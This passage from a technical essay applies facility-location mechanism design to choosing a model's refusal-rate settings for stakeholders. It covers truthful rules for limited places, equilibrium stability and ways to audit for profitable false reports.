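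The preprint reaches the same result through incentives. Suppose six people want 0, 0, 50, 55, 100 and 100, and there are three settings with two places each. If the two people at 0 stay fixed, the other four face a problem with two settings, and the only acceptable rule is innerpoint, which puts the middle setting at 55. If the two people at 100 stay fixed instead, innerpoint puts the middle setting at 50. These requirements conflict because a middle group has neighbours on both sides, and its setting cannot be at the end nearest each of them.

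An organisation can keep anonymity and truthfulness if it gives up Pareto optimality. Auricchio and colleagues propose the propagating median rule for any number of settings that have equal numbers of places and none to spare. The rule puts the first setting at the median of the middle group and works outwards. Each further setting must be at least as far from the edge of the neighbouring group as that group's own setting is, so nobody at the edge gains by switching.

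Suppose the nine stakeholders have three settings with three places each. The groups are at 5, 10 and 12; 15, 40 and 70; and 72, 75 and 80. The middle setting is 40. The stakeholder at 70 is 30 points from it, so the upper setting has to be at least 30 points from 70, which puts it at 100. The stakeholder at 15 is 25 points from the middle setting, so the lower setting has to be at −10.

The total distance is 185 points, while the best possible total is 70. The rule guarantees a total at most 4 times the best possible in this case, and no truthful, anonymous, deterministic rule can guarantee a lower ratio. Without limits, no such rule can guarantee any finite ratio for three settings.

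A refusal scale from 0 to 100 has no setting at −10. If the organisation used 0 instead, the stakeholder at 15 could report 11 to join the lower group, and their assigned setting would be 15 points away instead of 25.

The rule is also vulnerable to lies told to help others. If the stakeholder at 70 reports 40, their own setting stays at 40, but the upper setting no longer has to be kept at a distance and moves from 100 to 72. This cuts the total distance between it and the three people who use it from 73 points to 11. The stakeholder at 70 loses nothing by lying and might expect the upper group to return the favour.

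### The extended endpoint rule

When two settings have enough places in total but one has places for fewer than half the people, the innerpoint rule and related rules no longer offer a guarantee. Aziz and colleagues designed the extended endpoint rule to cover any two sizes.

The rule divides the range between the lowest and highest reports at its midpoint and assigns the setting with more places to the half with more people. If each half fits into its setting, the settings go at the two ends, as under the ordinary endpoint rule. If one half has too many people for its setting, those closest to the middle have to use the setting at the far end. The rule then moves the full half's own setting outwards, past the last report, until the nearest of these people is equally far from both settings, so that none of them can gain by pretending to be further out.

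The rule's total distance is at most 3n/2 times the best possible, or 12 times for eight people. The proof compares both totals with the range, the distance between the lowest and highest reports. In the hardest case, one setting is just large enough for its half and the other is too small. Any solution then has to put two people who are at least half the range apart in the same setting, so the best total is at least half the range. Under the rule, people in the fuller half are at most half the range from their setting and the others are at most the full range from theirs, so the total is at most 3n/4 times the range. Dividing this by half the range gives 3n/2. The greatest distance between any person and their setting is at most 4 times the best possible.

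These guarantees assume that the line of possible settings has no ends. Suppose four people want 10, 90, 90 and 100, and each setting has two places. The midpoint between 10 and 100 is 55, and three people are above it, so one of the people at 90 has to use the setting at 10, which is 80 points away. To remove their reason to lie, the rule puts the upper setting at 170, which is also 80 points from 90.

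A model cannot refuse 170% of borderline requests. If the organisation capped the upper setting at 100, the person at 90 who has to use the setting at 10 could report 95, take a place at the upper setting and be 10 points away instead of 80. The rule also relies on symmetric preferences, because it works by making two settings on opposite sides of a person equally unattractive. Someone at 90 who minded laxity more than strictness would prefer 170 to 10 and would have a reason to lie even if the scale had no upper limit.

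The extended endpoint rule can do badly even where no other truthful rule has a guarantee. With six places at one setting and two at the other, it gives the eight stakeholders settings of 5 and 139, for a total distance of 277 points. Putting both settings at the same point, anywhere between 15 and 70, would have given a total of 255. Where each setting can hold half the people, Auricchio and colleagues' extension of InnerGap has better guarantees and always keeps the settings within the range of the reports. For a refusal scale, the extended endpoint rule is mainly useful as a warning that a theorem about a line may not apply to a scale with ends.

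### What the organisation can give up

If the organisation has three settings with three places each, it cannot have everything. The table compares its options for the nine stakeholders.

| Rule | What it gives up | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| Best settings for the reports: 10, 40 and 75 | Truthfulness | 70, if everyone is honest |
| Serial dictatorship | Anonymity | 70 to 302, depending on the order |
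| Propagating median: −10, 40 and 100 | Pareto optimality, and staying on the scale | 185 |
| One common setting at the median, 40 | Pareto optimality, and any benefit from having three settings | 255 |

Putting all the settings at the median is the simplest option. It no longer matters who is assigned to which setting, so the rule is as truthful as it was with one unlimited setting, and the organisation can add phantoms as before. This option is easy to explain and suits an organisation that wants its model to treat everyone alike. But it has no finite guarantee, because when two camps would each fit exactly into a setting of their own, a common setting leaves at least one of them dissatisfied even though separate settings would satisfy both.

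Serial dictatorship puts the stakeholders in an order before anyone reports. The first gets a setting at their own position, then so does the next one who wants something different, and so on until the organisation has placed all the settings. The others then take places in order, each at the nearest setting with room. To keep the result Pareto optimal, Walsh has anyone who is equally far from two settings wait until the end, so that they don't take a place somebody else needs. Nobody gains by lying, because those who choose a setting get exactly what they want and the others get the best of what is left.

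The result depends heavily on the order. The total is 70 points if the first three stakeholders are at 10, 40 and 75 and the rest come in a suitable order, but 302 if the first three are at 72, 75 and 80, because everyone else then has to use one of those settings. Drawing the order by lot gives everyone the same chance in advance and keeps reporting truthful, but it could still produce three strict settings that a lax camp has to use. An organisation that already has a defensible order, such as hospitals before schools, should check where the first few stakeholders are likely to stand before committing to it.

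The best settings have by far the lowest total, but using them means giving up exact truthfulness, and the gains from lying are large here. The stakeholder at 70 has to use the setting at 40, and by reporting 74 they would get into the upper group, whose setting is only 5 points away. Tolerating small gains is not enough either. Fullerton and colleagues show that for two unlimited settings on a line, even rules that let a liar shrink their distance by up to a fixed factor have a worst-case ratio that grows with the number of people. They avoid this growth by moving the settings off the line, which in effect makes the service worse for everyone who uses it. An organisation could imitate that with delays or smaller allowances, but it would be harming honest stakeholders to discourage lying.

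The organisation may do better by running fewer settings. If the reviewers for the three settings can instead supervise two, with four places at one and five at the other, the InnerChoice rule gives a total distance of 60 points. Three settings could not get below 70, even if the organisation knew everyone's true position, because groups of three force the stakeholders at 15 and 70 to share a setting. The two-setting rule is also truthful and anonymous, and it never needs a setting outside the scale.

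## Placing several limited settings when some people go unserved

Suppose all nine stakeholders are on the panel again, and the organisation can supervise three deployments at each of two settings, so three stakeholders will go without a place. The organisation could assign the six places itself or let the stakeholders pick a setting and compete for its places.

### Choosing a setting and competing for its places

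Auricchio and colleagues extend the first-come-first-served game from one setting to several. The organisation collects positions and fixes the settings. Each person then chooses a setting. Among the people who choose the same setting, those whose true positions are closest to it get its places, and a list drawn up in advance breaks ties. As with one setting, anyone with a place gets a benefit of 1 minus their distance from the setting, and everyone else gets 0. The choices form an equilibrium if nobody could do better by switching settings.

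At least one equilibrium always exists. We can find one by picking the person and setting that are closest together, giving that person a place there, and repeating with the remaining people and places. Nobody then wants to switch, because any setting they would like better is full of people who are closer to it.

All equilibria have the same result when there is one setting, but their results may differ when there are two. Suppose five people are at 0, 30, 40, 50 and 90, and settings at 30 and 50 have two places each. The person at 40 is 10 points from both settings.

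| Setting chosen by the person at 40 | People served at 30 | People served at 50 | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 and 30 | 40 and 50 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 30 and 40 | 50 and 90 | 3.5 |

The person at 40 gets 0.9 either way, so they have no reason to prefer either setting. But if they choose 50, the person at 0 gets 0.7 and the person at 90 gets nothing. If they choose 30, the person at 90 gets 0.6 and the person at 0 gets nothing.

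More than one result is possible only because of an exact tie. If nobody is equally far from two settings, the person with the shortest distance holds the same place in every equilibrium, since they prefer it to any other and nobody can displace them. The same is then true of the next person, and so on. *Stable-Matching Voronoi Diagrams* (Barequet, Eppstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar process for post offices that can each serve only a limited area. Circles grow from all the post offices at the same speed and claim any free ground they reach, and each circle stops when its office has its quota. The resulting map is unique because tied points lie on borders, which have no area, whereas one tied person in a group of five is a fifth of the group.

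Near-ties cause trouble too. If the person at 40 were at 39, they would choose 30 and the total would be 3.51. If they were at 41, they would choose 50 and the total would be 3.61. That two-point difference in one person's position would decide which of two other people got a place.

### Why lying about a position doesn't help

The usual definition of truthfulness is incomplete when the outcome depends on what other people choose. Auricchio and colleagues call a rule absolutely truthful if nobody can get more after a false report than after an honest one, whatever settings the other people choose.

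Every percentile rule has this property. Like the rank rules for fully served groups, a percentile rule puts each setting at a fixed rank in the ordered list of reports, but it lets people choose between the settings. For example, the organisation could use the second and eighth of the nine reports, which are 10 and 75.

Suppose the stakeholder at 40 considers lying. The only effect of reporting a lower position can be to push the lower setting further down, and the only effect of reporting a higher one can be to push the upper setting further up. As with one setting, moving a setting away from them can't improve their place in its queue. The same argument holds for any position, any ranks and any number of settings, and for people who mind strictness more than laxity.

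Walsh observes that limits on places generally make truthful rules harder to design. The endpoint rule stopped being truthful once the organisation used reports to assign people to settings. With people at 0, 30, 40 and 50, and two places each at 0 and 50, the person at 30 gained by reporting 45. This lie achieves nothing if people choose for themselves and true positions decide who gets in. The settings remain 0 and 50, and the person at 40 is closer to 50 than the person at 30 is, so the person at 30 still ends up at 0.

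The definition compares an honest report with a false one while holding everyone else's choice fixed, but a false report could move a setting and lead rivals to choose differently. The proof does not cover that case, so an organisation should check it separately.

### Three stable layouts

Even with a truthful rule, the organisation may be unable to predict the total benefit. In the five-person example, a percentile rule places the settings at the second and fourth reports, and the total is either 3.5 or 3.6. Auricchio and colleagues call an absolutely truthful rule "equilibrium stable" if, for any given positions, every equilibrium has the same total benefit. Under a stable rule, the total also can't jump suddenly, as it does between 39 and 41, because a jump would mean two different totals at the exact tie.

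For two settings, the stable percentile rules have one of three layouts:

- All-in-one rules put both settings at the same report, so it makes no difference which one a person chooses.
- Side-by-side rules put the settings at neighbouring reports. Nobody is then between the settings, so nobody can be halfway between them.
- Wide-gap rules put them far enough apart that the reports from the lower setting to the upper one, counting both, are at least as many as the places. The closest people to one setting are then never needed to fill the other.

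With six places, a wide gap must include at least six reports. The second and eighth reports qualify because they span seven reports, counting both ends, but the third and seventh span only five.

| Reports used for the settings | Settings | Stable? | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth, for both | 40 and 40 | Yes | 4.55 |
| Fourth and fifth | 15 and 40 | Yes | 5.30 |
| Second and eighth | 10 and 75 | Yes | 5.85 |
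| Third and seventh | 12 and 72 | No | 5.90 |

The unstable rule does best here, and no pair of settings could do better for these nine people. The outcome is also unique, because nobody the settings could serve is equally far from both. With other positions, though, the same ranks can allow more than one outcome. Suppose two people are at 0, one at 40, three at 50, one at 60 and two at 90. The settings are then 40 and 60, and the total is 5.4 if two of the people at 50 get places at 40, but 5.3 if two of them get places at 60.

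An unstable rule can let an indifferent person decide who else gets in, which makes that person an obvious target for favours or pressure. This is a stronger reason to want stability than a difference of 0.1, which may seem too small to worry about. Stability does not remove every such case, because it fixes only the total. If several people are equally far from a setting, which of them gets its last place may still vary.

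### How good the guarantees are

The wide-gap rule for the nine stakeholders guarantees at least five sixths of the best possible total benefit. Each setting is at somebody's position, so that person gets a benefit of 1. The other two places at each setting go to the next closest people, whose combined distance from the setting is no more than that of its neighbours in the ordered list, one on each side. The lower setting's left-hand neighbour is between 0 and that setting, and the upper setting's right-hand neighbour is between that setting and 100. The distances from the two middle neighbours to their own settings add up to no more than the gap between the settings. All these distances together cannot exceed the length of the scale, which counts as 1, so the total benefit is at least 5. No pair of settings could yield more than 6, so the best possible total is at most 1.2 times the rule's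 total.

For two settings with k places each and at least 3k people, the best wide-gap rule has a ratio of 4/(3 + 1/k). This ratio is 1 with one place at each setting, 1.2 with three, and close to 4/3 with many. With nine stakeholders and three places at each setting, which just meets the condition, putting both settings at the median has a ratio of 12/7, or about 1.71. Side-by-side rules have similarly weak guarantees in large groups, because neighbouring reports can coincide.

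The guarantee weakens if the settings differ in size or if nearly everyone gets a place. With five places at one setting and one at the other, the best guaranteed ratio for nine people is 1.5. With four places at each setting, eight of the nine reports must lie between the settings, counting the two reports used as settings, so the organisation has to use the first and eighth or the second and ninth. If one person wants 0 and eight want 100, the first and eighth reports yield a total of 5, while two settings at 100 would yield 8. An organisation that could staff eight places should still do so, because the total can be higher even when the guaranteed ratio is worse. On the actual positions, the first and eighth reports yield 7.65 with eight places, compared with 5.85 for the ranks with the best guarantee with six.

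Adding settings of the same size improves the guarantee. With m settings of k places each, suitably spaced, the total distance is never more than (k − 1)/2 times the length of the scale, however many settings there are. The best possible benefit is at most mk, so the loss becomes less important as m grows:

ratio ≤ mk / (mk − (k − 1)/2) < 1 + 1/(2m − 1)

Auricchio and colleagues prove this bound for groups of at least 2km people. Their introduction gives a looser bound, 1 + 1/(m − 1), but the theorem in the full text supports the tighter one. The conference version, *On the Capacitated Facility Location Problem with Scarce Resources* (Auricchio, Clough and Zhang, 2024), also gives the tighter bound. It is 1.2 for three settings and about 1.11 for five.

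Smaller groups can sometimes get the same protection. The proof requires at least 2k reports from each setting to the next, counting both, and enough people beyond the outer settings. If the organisation ran three settings with two places each for the nine stakeholders, it could use the second, fifth and eighth reports, which are 10, 40 and 75. The ratio would be at most 1.09, better than the 1.2 for two settings with three places each. But the actual total would be 5.70, less than the 5.85 from two settings, because the second place at 40 would go to the stakeholder at 15, who is 25 points away.

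Four settings with two places each would need at least ten people. With nine people, the organisation could put two settings at one point and two at another, which would work like two settings with four places each.

These figures look far better than those for unlimited settings, where no truthful, anonymous rule that avoids chance can guarantee a finite ratio for three or more settings. Much of the difference arises because the earlier ratios compare total distances, while these compare benefits. If a rule leaves someone 10 points away when a perfect setting was possible, its ratio is infinite for distance but 1.11 for benefit.

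Stability is much harder to achieve if the organisation measures the behaviour on two scales, such as how often the model refuses and how fully it explains its refusals. With one scale, a person who is equally far from two settings must be halfway between them, but with two scales that person can be anywhere along a line of points, so keeping the settings far apart no longer prevents ties from mattering. The only stable percentile rules either put both settings at the same point or let them differ on one scale, where they must be at neighbouring reports. If both settings are at the median on each scale, the ratio can approach 3.41. An organisation that wants two clearly different settings should therefore let them differ on a single scale.

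### Populations that are typical or known

Worst cases may be rare, so Auricchio and colleagues also tested their rules on simulated groups of 10 to 50 people. They drew positions from uniform, triangular and bell-shaped distributions, with 500 groups per case. The wide-gap rules with the best guarantees stayed close to the best possible total at every group size. The endpoint rule did worse, and with equal settings it fell further behind as groups grew. When the researchers mixed people from different distributions, the ratio of the best total to the total achieved peaked at 1.01. The true ratios may be lower, because the researchers used an upper limit on the best total. None of the simulated populations was split into two camps, so the results are weaker evidence for a panel like the nine stakeholders.

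An organisation that has surveyed its users can choose ranks to suit them. For two settings in a large population, Auricchio and Zhang work out when a stable percentile rule can match the best possible result. Suppose the lower setting has places for a share q₁ of the population and the upper setting for a share q₂. In the best arrangement, each setting is in the middle of the people it serves, so at least q₁/2 of the population is below the lower setting and at least q₂/2 is above the upper one. That leaves at most 1 − (q₁ + q₂)/2 of the population between them, while stability requires at least q₁ + q₂. A rule can meet both conditions only if the two settings together have places for no more than two thirds of the population.

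Even then, whether a stable rule can be optimal depends on how people's positions are distributed. If positions are most common in the middle, the best settings are too close together to be stable. In one of Auricchio and Zhang's examples, each setting has places for 20% of the people, and the best settings are at the 40th and 60th percentiles. Only 20% of the population is between them, but stability requires 40%. If positions become steadily rarer from one end of the scale to the other, no stable rule is optimal either.

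A population split symmetrically between the two ends is the favourable case. If each setting has places for a share q of the population, and q is at most a third, the best settings are stable and have a share q/2 of the population beyond them at each end. For nine people and three places at each setting, that again points to the second and eighth reports. An organisation that expects two camps of similar size can therefore use the ranks with the best guarantee and lose little on its own population.

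Requiring stability reduces the total only slightly. Auricchio and Zhang wrote a search routine that tries pairs of settings with a wide enough gap and keeps the best. For a symmetrical population concentrated in the middle, with places for 30% at each setting, it selected the 20th and 80th percentiles, which have the minimum gap that stability requires. In simulations with 20 to 100 people, averaged over 10,000 groups, the best possible total was at most 1.02 times the total under the chosen rules.

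This also works when groups within the population differ. If hospitals and schools have different spreads of opinion, the organisation can average the two, weighted by the number of people in each, and choose ranks for the combined population. The difference between a rule's expected total and its large-population limit shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the method suits hundreds of users better than a panel of nine. A wrong estimate of the population makes the settings less efficient but gives nobody a reason to lie, provided the organisation fixes the ranks before seeing the reports.

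### What self-selection demands

Letting people choose works only if they know how well each setting suits them, and they may also need to know who else is competing. In the example with people at 0, 30, 40 and 50, the person at 30 would prefer the setting at 50. If each person could apply only once, this person might apply there, lose to the person at 40 and get no place, while a place at 0 stayed empty.

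Taking applications in rounds solves this problem. In each round, the applicants closest to a setting provisionally get its places, and anyone turned away can apply to another setting. The process stops when everyone without a place has run out of settings to apply to. This is the deferred acceptance procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley devised for college admissions, and Barequet and colleagues compare their growing circles to it. The procedure always ends in an equilibrium, and people do not have to guess what others will do. The organisation should let stakeholders try each setting before the first round, because the position they gave on a scale of 0 to 100 may be a poor guide to how a model set at 75 handles their work.

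Access must also be based on true fit at every setting, as it is in the single-setting model of Aziz and colleagues, so the organisation again needs evidence of fit that does not come from the reports. If it judges closeness by reported positions, a stakeholder can gain by lying. With settings at the second and eighth reports, the stakeholder at 40 gets no place if they report truthfully. If they report 11, the settings stay at 10 and 75, but they appear to be only 1 point from the lower one, so they get a place there and their benefit rises from 0 to 0.70.

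An organisation without such evidence can draw six of the nine stakeholders by lottery before it asks for positions. There are then exactly enough places for the winners, so the organisation can use the innerpoint rule, under which no one gains by misreporting even though reports determine who is assigned to which setting. Over the 84 possible draws, the average total benefit is 5.25, about a tenth less than the 5.85 from the wide-gap rule with access by true fit, but the organisation doesn't have to judge how well a setting suits anyone.

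## Testing the procedure for profitable false reports

The proofs that a rule is truthful cover the rule as written, but stakeholders deal with what the organisation actually does, including the software that computes the setting, the tie-breaking method and the people who give out places. An auditor can test all of this together by trying false reports and checking whether anyone gains.

### Searching for a profitable lie

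The auditor starts with a list of true positions, real or invented, and runs the procedure with honest reports. They then pick one stakeholder, replace that person's report with each point on a grid, and rerun the whole procedure each time, keeping the other reports fixed. Each run has to recompute both the setting and who gets a place. The auditor measures the result by the stakeholder's true position:

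gain = benefit after the false report − benefit after the honest report

The test measures the largest gain that any stakeholder can get from any report. Trying every whole number from 0 to 100 as a report for each of nine stakeholders takes 909 runs.

Suppose there is one setting with four places. The setting is the median, and ties for a place go to the lower position. Benefit is again 1 minus distance on a scale from 0 to 1, except that anyone without a place gets 0.

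| True position | Benefit if honest | Largest gain, access by true fit | Largest gain, admission by closest report | Reports that achieve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 11 to 40 |
| 10, 12, 15 and 40 | 0.70 to 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 40 to 69 |
| 72 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 40 to 69 |
| 75 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 40 to 69 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 40 to 69 |

With access by true fit, no one gains by misreporting, as the proof implies. With admission by closest report, all five people who would otherwise go without a place can get one by misreporting. The largest gain, 0.70, goes to the stakeholder at 70, who can get a place by reporting 69. This stakeholder is as close to 40 as the one at 10 and misses out only because of the tie-break. If ties went to the higher position instead, the stakeholder at 10 could gain the same amount by reporting 11.

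In the auditor's program, these two tests differ only in whether the access step uses the true positions or the reports. An auditor who used the wrong list would pass a procedure that rewards lying or fail one that doesn't. If staff give out the places, the auditor has to send them test applications that differ only in the stated position.

The auditor should also run the test on a rule known to reward lying, to check that the test finds the gains. The rule that always picks the setting with the highest total benefit is a good choice. With access by true fit and a grid of whole numbers, the most that any of the nine stakeholders can gain by lying under this rule is 0.98. The stakeholder at 75 can gain 0.97 by reporting 72, which moves the setting from 10 to 72.

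A grid with a point only every five units would miss that lie, because only reports between 70 and 74 benefit this stakeholder. In *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, which is mainly about auctions, Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) prove that a uniform grid comes close to finding the largest average gain if the points at which a person's benefit jumps are not bunched together. An auditor who doesn't know where the jumps are can add points just above and below everyone else's report, then refine the grid until the result stops changing.

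If a procedure uses chance, the auditor should compare average benefits, since a lucky draw after a false report is not a gain from lying. Chosen outcomes can also vary without a lie. Auricchio and colleagues show that when people choose between several limited settings, the same settings can lead to more than one stable outcome. In the earlier example with people at 0, 30, 40, 50 and 90, the person at 0 gets either 0.7 or nothing, depending on which setting the person at 40 chooses. If the person at 0 falsely reports 5, neither setting moves, but an auditor who compared the worse outcome after the honest report with the better one after the false report would record a gain of 0.7. The auditor should therefore list every stable outcome before and after each lie, and check whether the lie itself changed what other people chose.

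### What a clean result leaves open

Testing nine particular positions doesn't show whether other panels allow a profitable lie. There are about 4.3 trillion sets of nine whole-number positions, so the auditor can try only a sample. If they draw 1,000 panels at random and find no profitable lie, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of panels drawn in the same way contain one that the grid would catch. They can infer little from this about a real panel with two opposed camps if the simulated panels were spread evenly.

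*On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) studies auctions whose inner workings the tester cannot see. Ruling out every violation, including a single hidden one, can take a number of queries that grows like 2ⁿ for n bidders, even if each bidder has only two possible bids. It takes far fewer queries to tell a truthful auction from one in which at least a share ε of the outcomes would have to change to make it truthful. That number is about n/ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, or 900 for nine bidders and a share of 1%. Their method also holds everyone else's bids fixed while it varies one person's. The exact numbers may not carry over to a refusal scale, but a search like this is better at finding common faults than rare ones.

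The basic search also assumes that everyone else reports honestly, so it tests a weaker standard than the one Aziz and colleagues use. They note that some rules meet only the weaker standard and can produce more total benefit than the median. To test the stricter standard, the auditor should draw the other people's reports separately from their true positions.

The auditor should test the procedure with the same number of settings that the organisation will use, because a rule such as Jia's stops being truthful when there are four settings.

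Some rules allow an exact check. Rogowski and Dziubiński (2026), in *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs*, study rules that place one setting with unlimited places on a network, of which a line is the simplest case. Their method applies to rules that choose at random among simple rules, with probabilities that change linearly with the reports within each of finitely many regions. Checking whether such a rule is truthful reduces to finitely many tests of whether a quadratic expression ever falls below zero. With exact arithmetic, the check either proves that the rule is truthful or returns positions at which somebody gains by lying.

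Rogowski and Dziubiński had language models develop the programs that searched for good rules, and used the exact check to certify the results. For three people on a circle, they found a truthful rule whose total distance is at most 1.10747 times the best possible, and proved that no truthful rule can guarantee a ratio below 1.0591. An organisation with one unlimited setting on a line can already use the median, so it would need this method only for a more unusual rule. The method does not cover limited places.

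### Searching for joint lies

Testing every pair of stakeholders on the whole-number grid takes about 367,000 runs, and testing every group of three takes about 87 million. When everyone has a place, the organisation can skip these group tests for the median and related rules. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* notes that if preferences are single-peaked, a rule that prevents individuals from gaining by lying also prevents groups from doing so.

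Limited places create a loophole because people who won't get a place may not care where the setting goes. With four places and access by true fit, the stakeholder at 5 gets nothing at a setting of 40. If they report 80, the median rises to 70. The benefit of the stakeholder at 80 then rises from 0 to 0.90, and the stakeholder at 40 loses their place. The stakeholder at 5 still gets nothing, so they have no reason of their own to lie, but they might do it in return for a favour. A search that counts only joint lies that benefit every member of the group would miss this one, so the auditor should count any joint lie that helps at least one member and harms none.

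De, Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference*, assume that some people have single-peaked preferences and others don't care about the outcome at all. They show that with three or more people, if every setting must be a possible outcome, only target rules resist such lies by pairs. A target rule fixes a target in advance and chooses it whenever there are positions on both sides of it. Otherwise it chooses the position closest to the target. If nobody cares about the outcome, it uses a fixed default.

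The match with limited places is not exact, because the stakeholder at 5 would care about a setting of 10. But a target of 50, equivalent to putting all eight phantoms at 50, closes the loophole on this panel. Five stakeholders are below 50 and four are above, so no pair can move the setting. The total benefit is 3.23, slightly more than the median's 3.17. As before, the drawback is that a lone dissenter can hold the setting at 50.

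If some preferences fail the ranking check, a group may be able to gain by lying. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* studies lies that a group can recognise as profitable without knowing how anyone else will vote, by comparing the outcomes that each joint report leaves possible. With nine voters and unrestricted preferences, no group of four or fewer has such a lie under the median, but some group of five does. An auditor who can't search every group should therefore look closely at groups large enough to form a majority.

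### Allowing a small gain

An organisation may decide to accept a rule that rewards lying only slightly. Such a rule is called approximately strategyproof, a term with two common definitions. Under the additive definition, which Balcan and colleagues use, no one can gain more than a fixed amount γ by lying. Under the multiplicative definition, no one can reduce their distance from the setting by more than a fixed factor by lying.

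A small γ does not ensure truthful reports. Under the mean, if everyone has a place, the most any of the nine stakeholders can gain is 0.033, which the one at 70 gets by reporting 100. On any panel of nine, the gain is at most 0.111, because one report can't move the mean by more than 11.1 points. But exaggerating takes no effort, and the reports reveal little once everybody does it. A tolerance makes sense only if finding and telling the lie takes more effort than the gain is worth.

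Fullerton and colleagues use the multiplicative definition for two unlimited settings. Their rule finds the best pair of settings for the reports, then moves each setting off the line by the lowest possible total distance divided by the number of people who use that setting. This adds the same amount to the distance of everyone who uses the setting. For each setting, these additions sum to the lowest possible total, so the final total is at most three times the lowest possible, but no one can reduce their distance by a factor of more than about 11.2 by lying.

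In the earlier example with people at 2, 50, 50 and 99, the person at 2 could change the best settings from 50 and 99 to 0 and 50 by reporting 0.

| | Distance for the person at 2, if honest | After reporting 0 | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings on the line | 48 | 2 | 24 |
| Settings moved off the line | 64 | 51 | 1.25 |

The lie now gains much less, but honest people end up worse off. The two people at 50 would have had a perfect setting and are now 16 points from it, and the total rises from 48 to 144. A second version of the rule also keeps small changes in the reports from causing large changes in the settings, but its total can be up to 15 times the best possible. With a factor of 11.2, people can still gain a lot by lying, so the innerpoint rule or a common setting will usually be the better choice.

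### Rules learned from data

Researchers have also used computers to search for rules that keep both the total distance and the gain from lying low. Thach, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design*, had a language model write rules as short programs. Their system, LLMMech, kept the best programs, asked the model to vary them, and penalised any whose measured gain from lying exceeded a small tolerance. They compared its rules with those of two neural networks from earlier work. MoulinNet can learn only rules built from Moulin's formula, while RegretNet can learn almost any rule, but its training penalises gains from lying.

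For each test, they drew 1,000 sets of positions and tried ten false reports per person. The table shows the results for five people with evenly distributed positions, one of whom counted five times as much as each of the others. Distances are in points on a scale from 0 to 100. To calculate the gain, they averaged each person's best gain over the 1,000 sets and took the largest average.

| Rule | Distance, two settings | Gain, two settings | Distance, four settings | Gain, four settings |
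|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best percentile rule | 8.12 | 0 | 1.70 | 0 |
| MoulinNet | 5.38 | 0 | 1.24 | 0 |
| RegretNet | 6.32 | 0.04 | 3.09 | 0.03 |
| LLMMech, best version | 5.24 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Best settings, ignoring lies | 4.38 | Not reported | 0.47 | Not reported |

The small gains are averages, so they can hide a few large ones. With two settings and normally distributed positions, LLMMech's rule had an average distance of 2.303 points, the same as the best possible settings when lying is ignored. It had probably found the rule that always picks the best pair. That rule can reward lying enormously, but the measured gain was only 0.4 points.

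A test can measure zero gain from false reports even when the rule allows such gains in other groups. One learned rule placed two settings, one at the weighted median of each half of the ordered reports. In the tests with five people, it always used the first and fourth reports, so no one could gain by lying. Thach and colleagues then found a group of six in which someone could gain by lying under the same program. The person third from the bottom was 15.4 points from the nearest setting. By reporting a higher position, they could join the upper half, where their large weight moved the setting to their false report, just over 7.7 points from their true position.

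Thach and colleagues could find this flaw because the rule was a readable program, and that readability is a good reason to prefer such rules to neural networks. With only one setting, the programs always resembled a generalized median rule, so an organisation with one setting has little to gain from a learned rule.

The auditor can also use machine learning. *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (2024) describes training neural networks of various sizes to find profitable lies from only partial information about other people's votes. If only a large network succeeds, the rule can be manipulated, but doing so is hard in practice.

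### Signs of lying in real reports

The organisation can't observe true positions, but patterns in the reports may suggest that people are lying. All of these patterns also have innocent explanations.

| Pattern | How lying could cause it | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many reports just inside an admission threshold and few just outside | People adjust their reports to get in | The threshold is a round number, or many people really are there | Whether the cluster moves when the threshold does |
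| Reports change after the organisation announces the rule | People adapt to the rule | The announcement made the scale clearer, or discussion changed minds | Whether their rankings of sample answers changed too |
| Many reports at 0 or 100 | People expect an average and exaggerate | Some want an extreme, or use the ends to show strong feelings | Whether they also rank the most extreme answers first |
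| Several identical reports | Allies coordinate, or one person reports several times | Similar businesses have similar needs or the same adviser | Identities and ownership |
| Many reports close to the expected setting | People want to look like a good fit | People are offering a compromise | Whether they later complain about the setting |

Suppose 200 clinics apply to a pilot that admits anyone whose report is between 13 and 67. If 24 clinics report 63 to 67 and only three report 68 to 72, chance is a poor explanation. If each of these 27 clinics were equally likely to be in either band, 24 or more would land in the lower band about once in 40,000 times. Each band contains one multiple of five, so a preference for round numbers doesn't explain the gap either, though it might have if the threshold had been 70.

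A baseline makes a change in reports easier to interpret. The organisation can have stakeholders rank sample answers before it announces the rule, then compare each person's report with the answer they ranked first. A mismatch may still be a mistake, since many participants in Puppe and Rollmann's experiment misreported when they had nothing to gain.

The organisation should respond to these patterns by examining the procedure, not by discarding individual reports on suspicion. Dropping the report of 80 could move the setting from 40 to 15, just as that stakeholder's abstention could. Discarding suspicious reports would also give stakeholders a reason to report whatever looks least suspicious.

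### Checking the setting and the places after deployment

Stakeholders who reported honestly still need to know that the deployed model uses the setting the rule chose. The auditor can send it new borderline requests through ordinary user accounts and count the refusals. With 200 requests and a true refusal rate of 40%, the measured rate will usually fall between 33% and 47%, so this test could easily fail to detect a model set at 45%. Measuring the rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,300 requests.

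The auditor should also compare the deployed model's answers with those of the version that stakeholders saw when they ranked the settings, because the two can refuse the same number of requests without refusing the same ones. If each refuses 80 of 200 requests but they have only 50 refusals in common, they disagree on 60. The organisation should repeat the check whenever it retrains the model or changes its instructions, and should test every setting separately.

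The auditor should also check whether the limit on places was real. Suppose the organisation offered four places because its two reviewers work ten days a week between them and it expected each deployment to need two and a half days of review. If their records show that a deployment takes only a day and a quarter, the reviewers can supervise eight. If it takes four days, they can properly supervise only two, and the other two lack the supervision that justified the limit. The auditor should look too for places that stayed empty while people were waiting, and for users whom the organisation admitted without announcing it.

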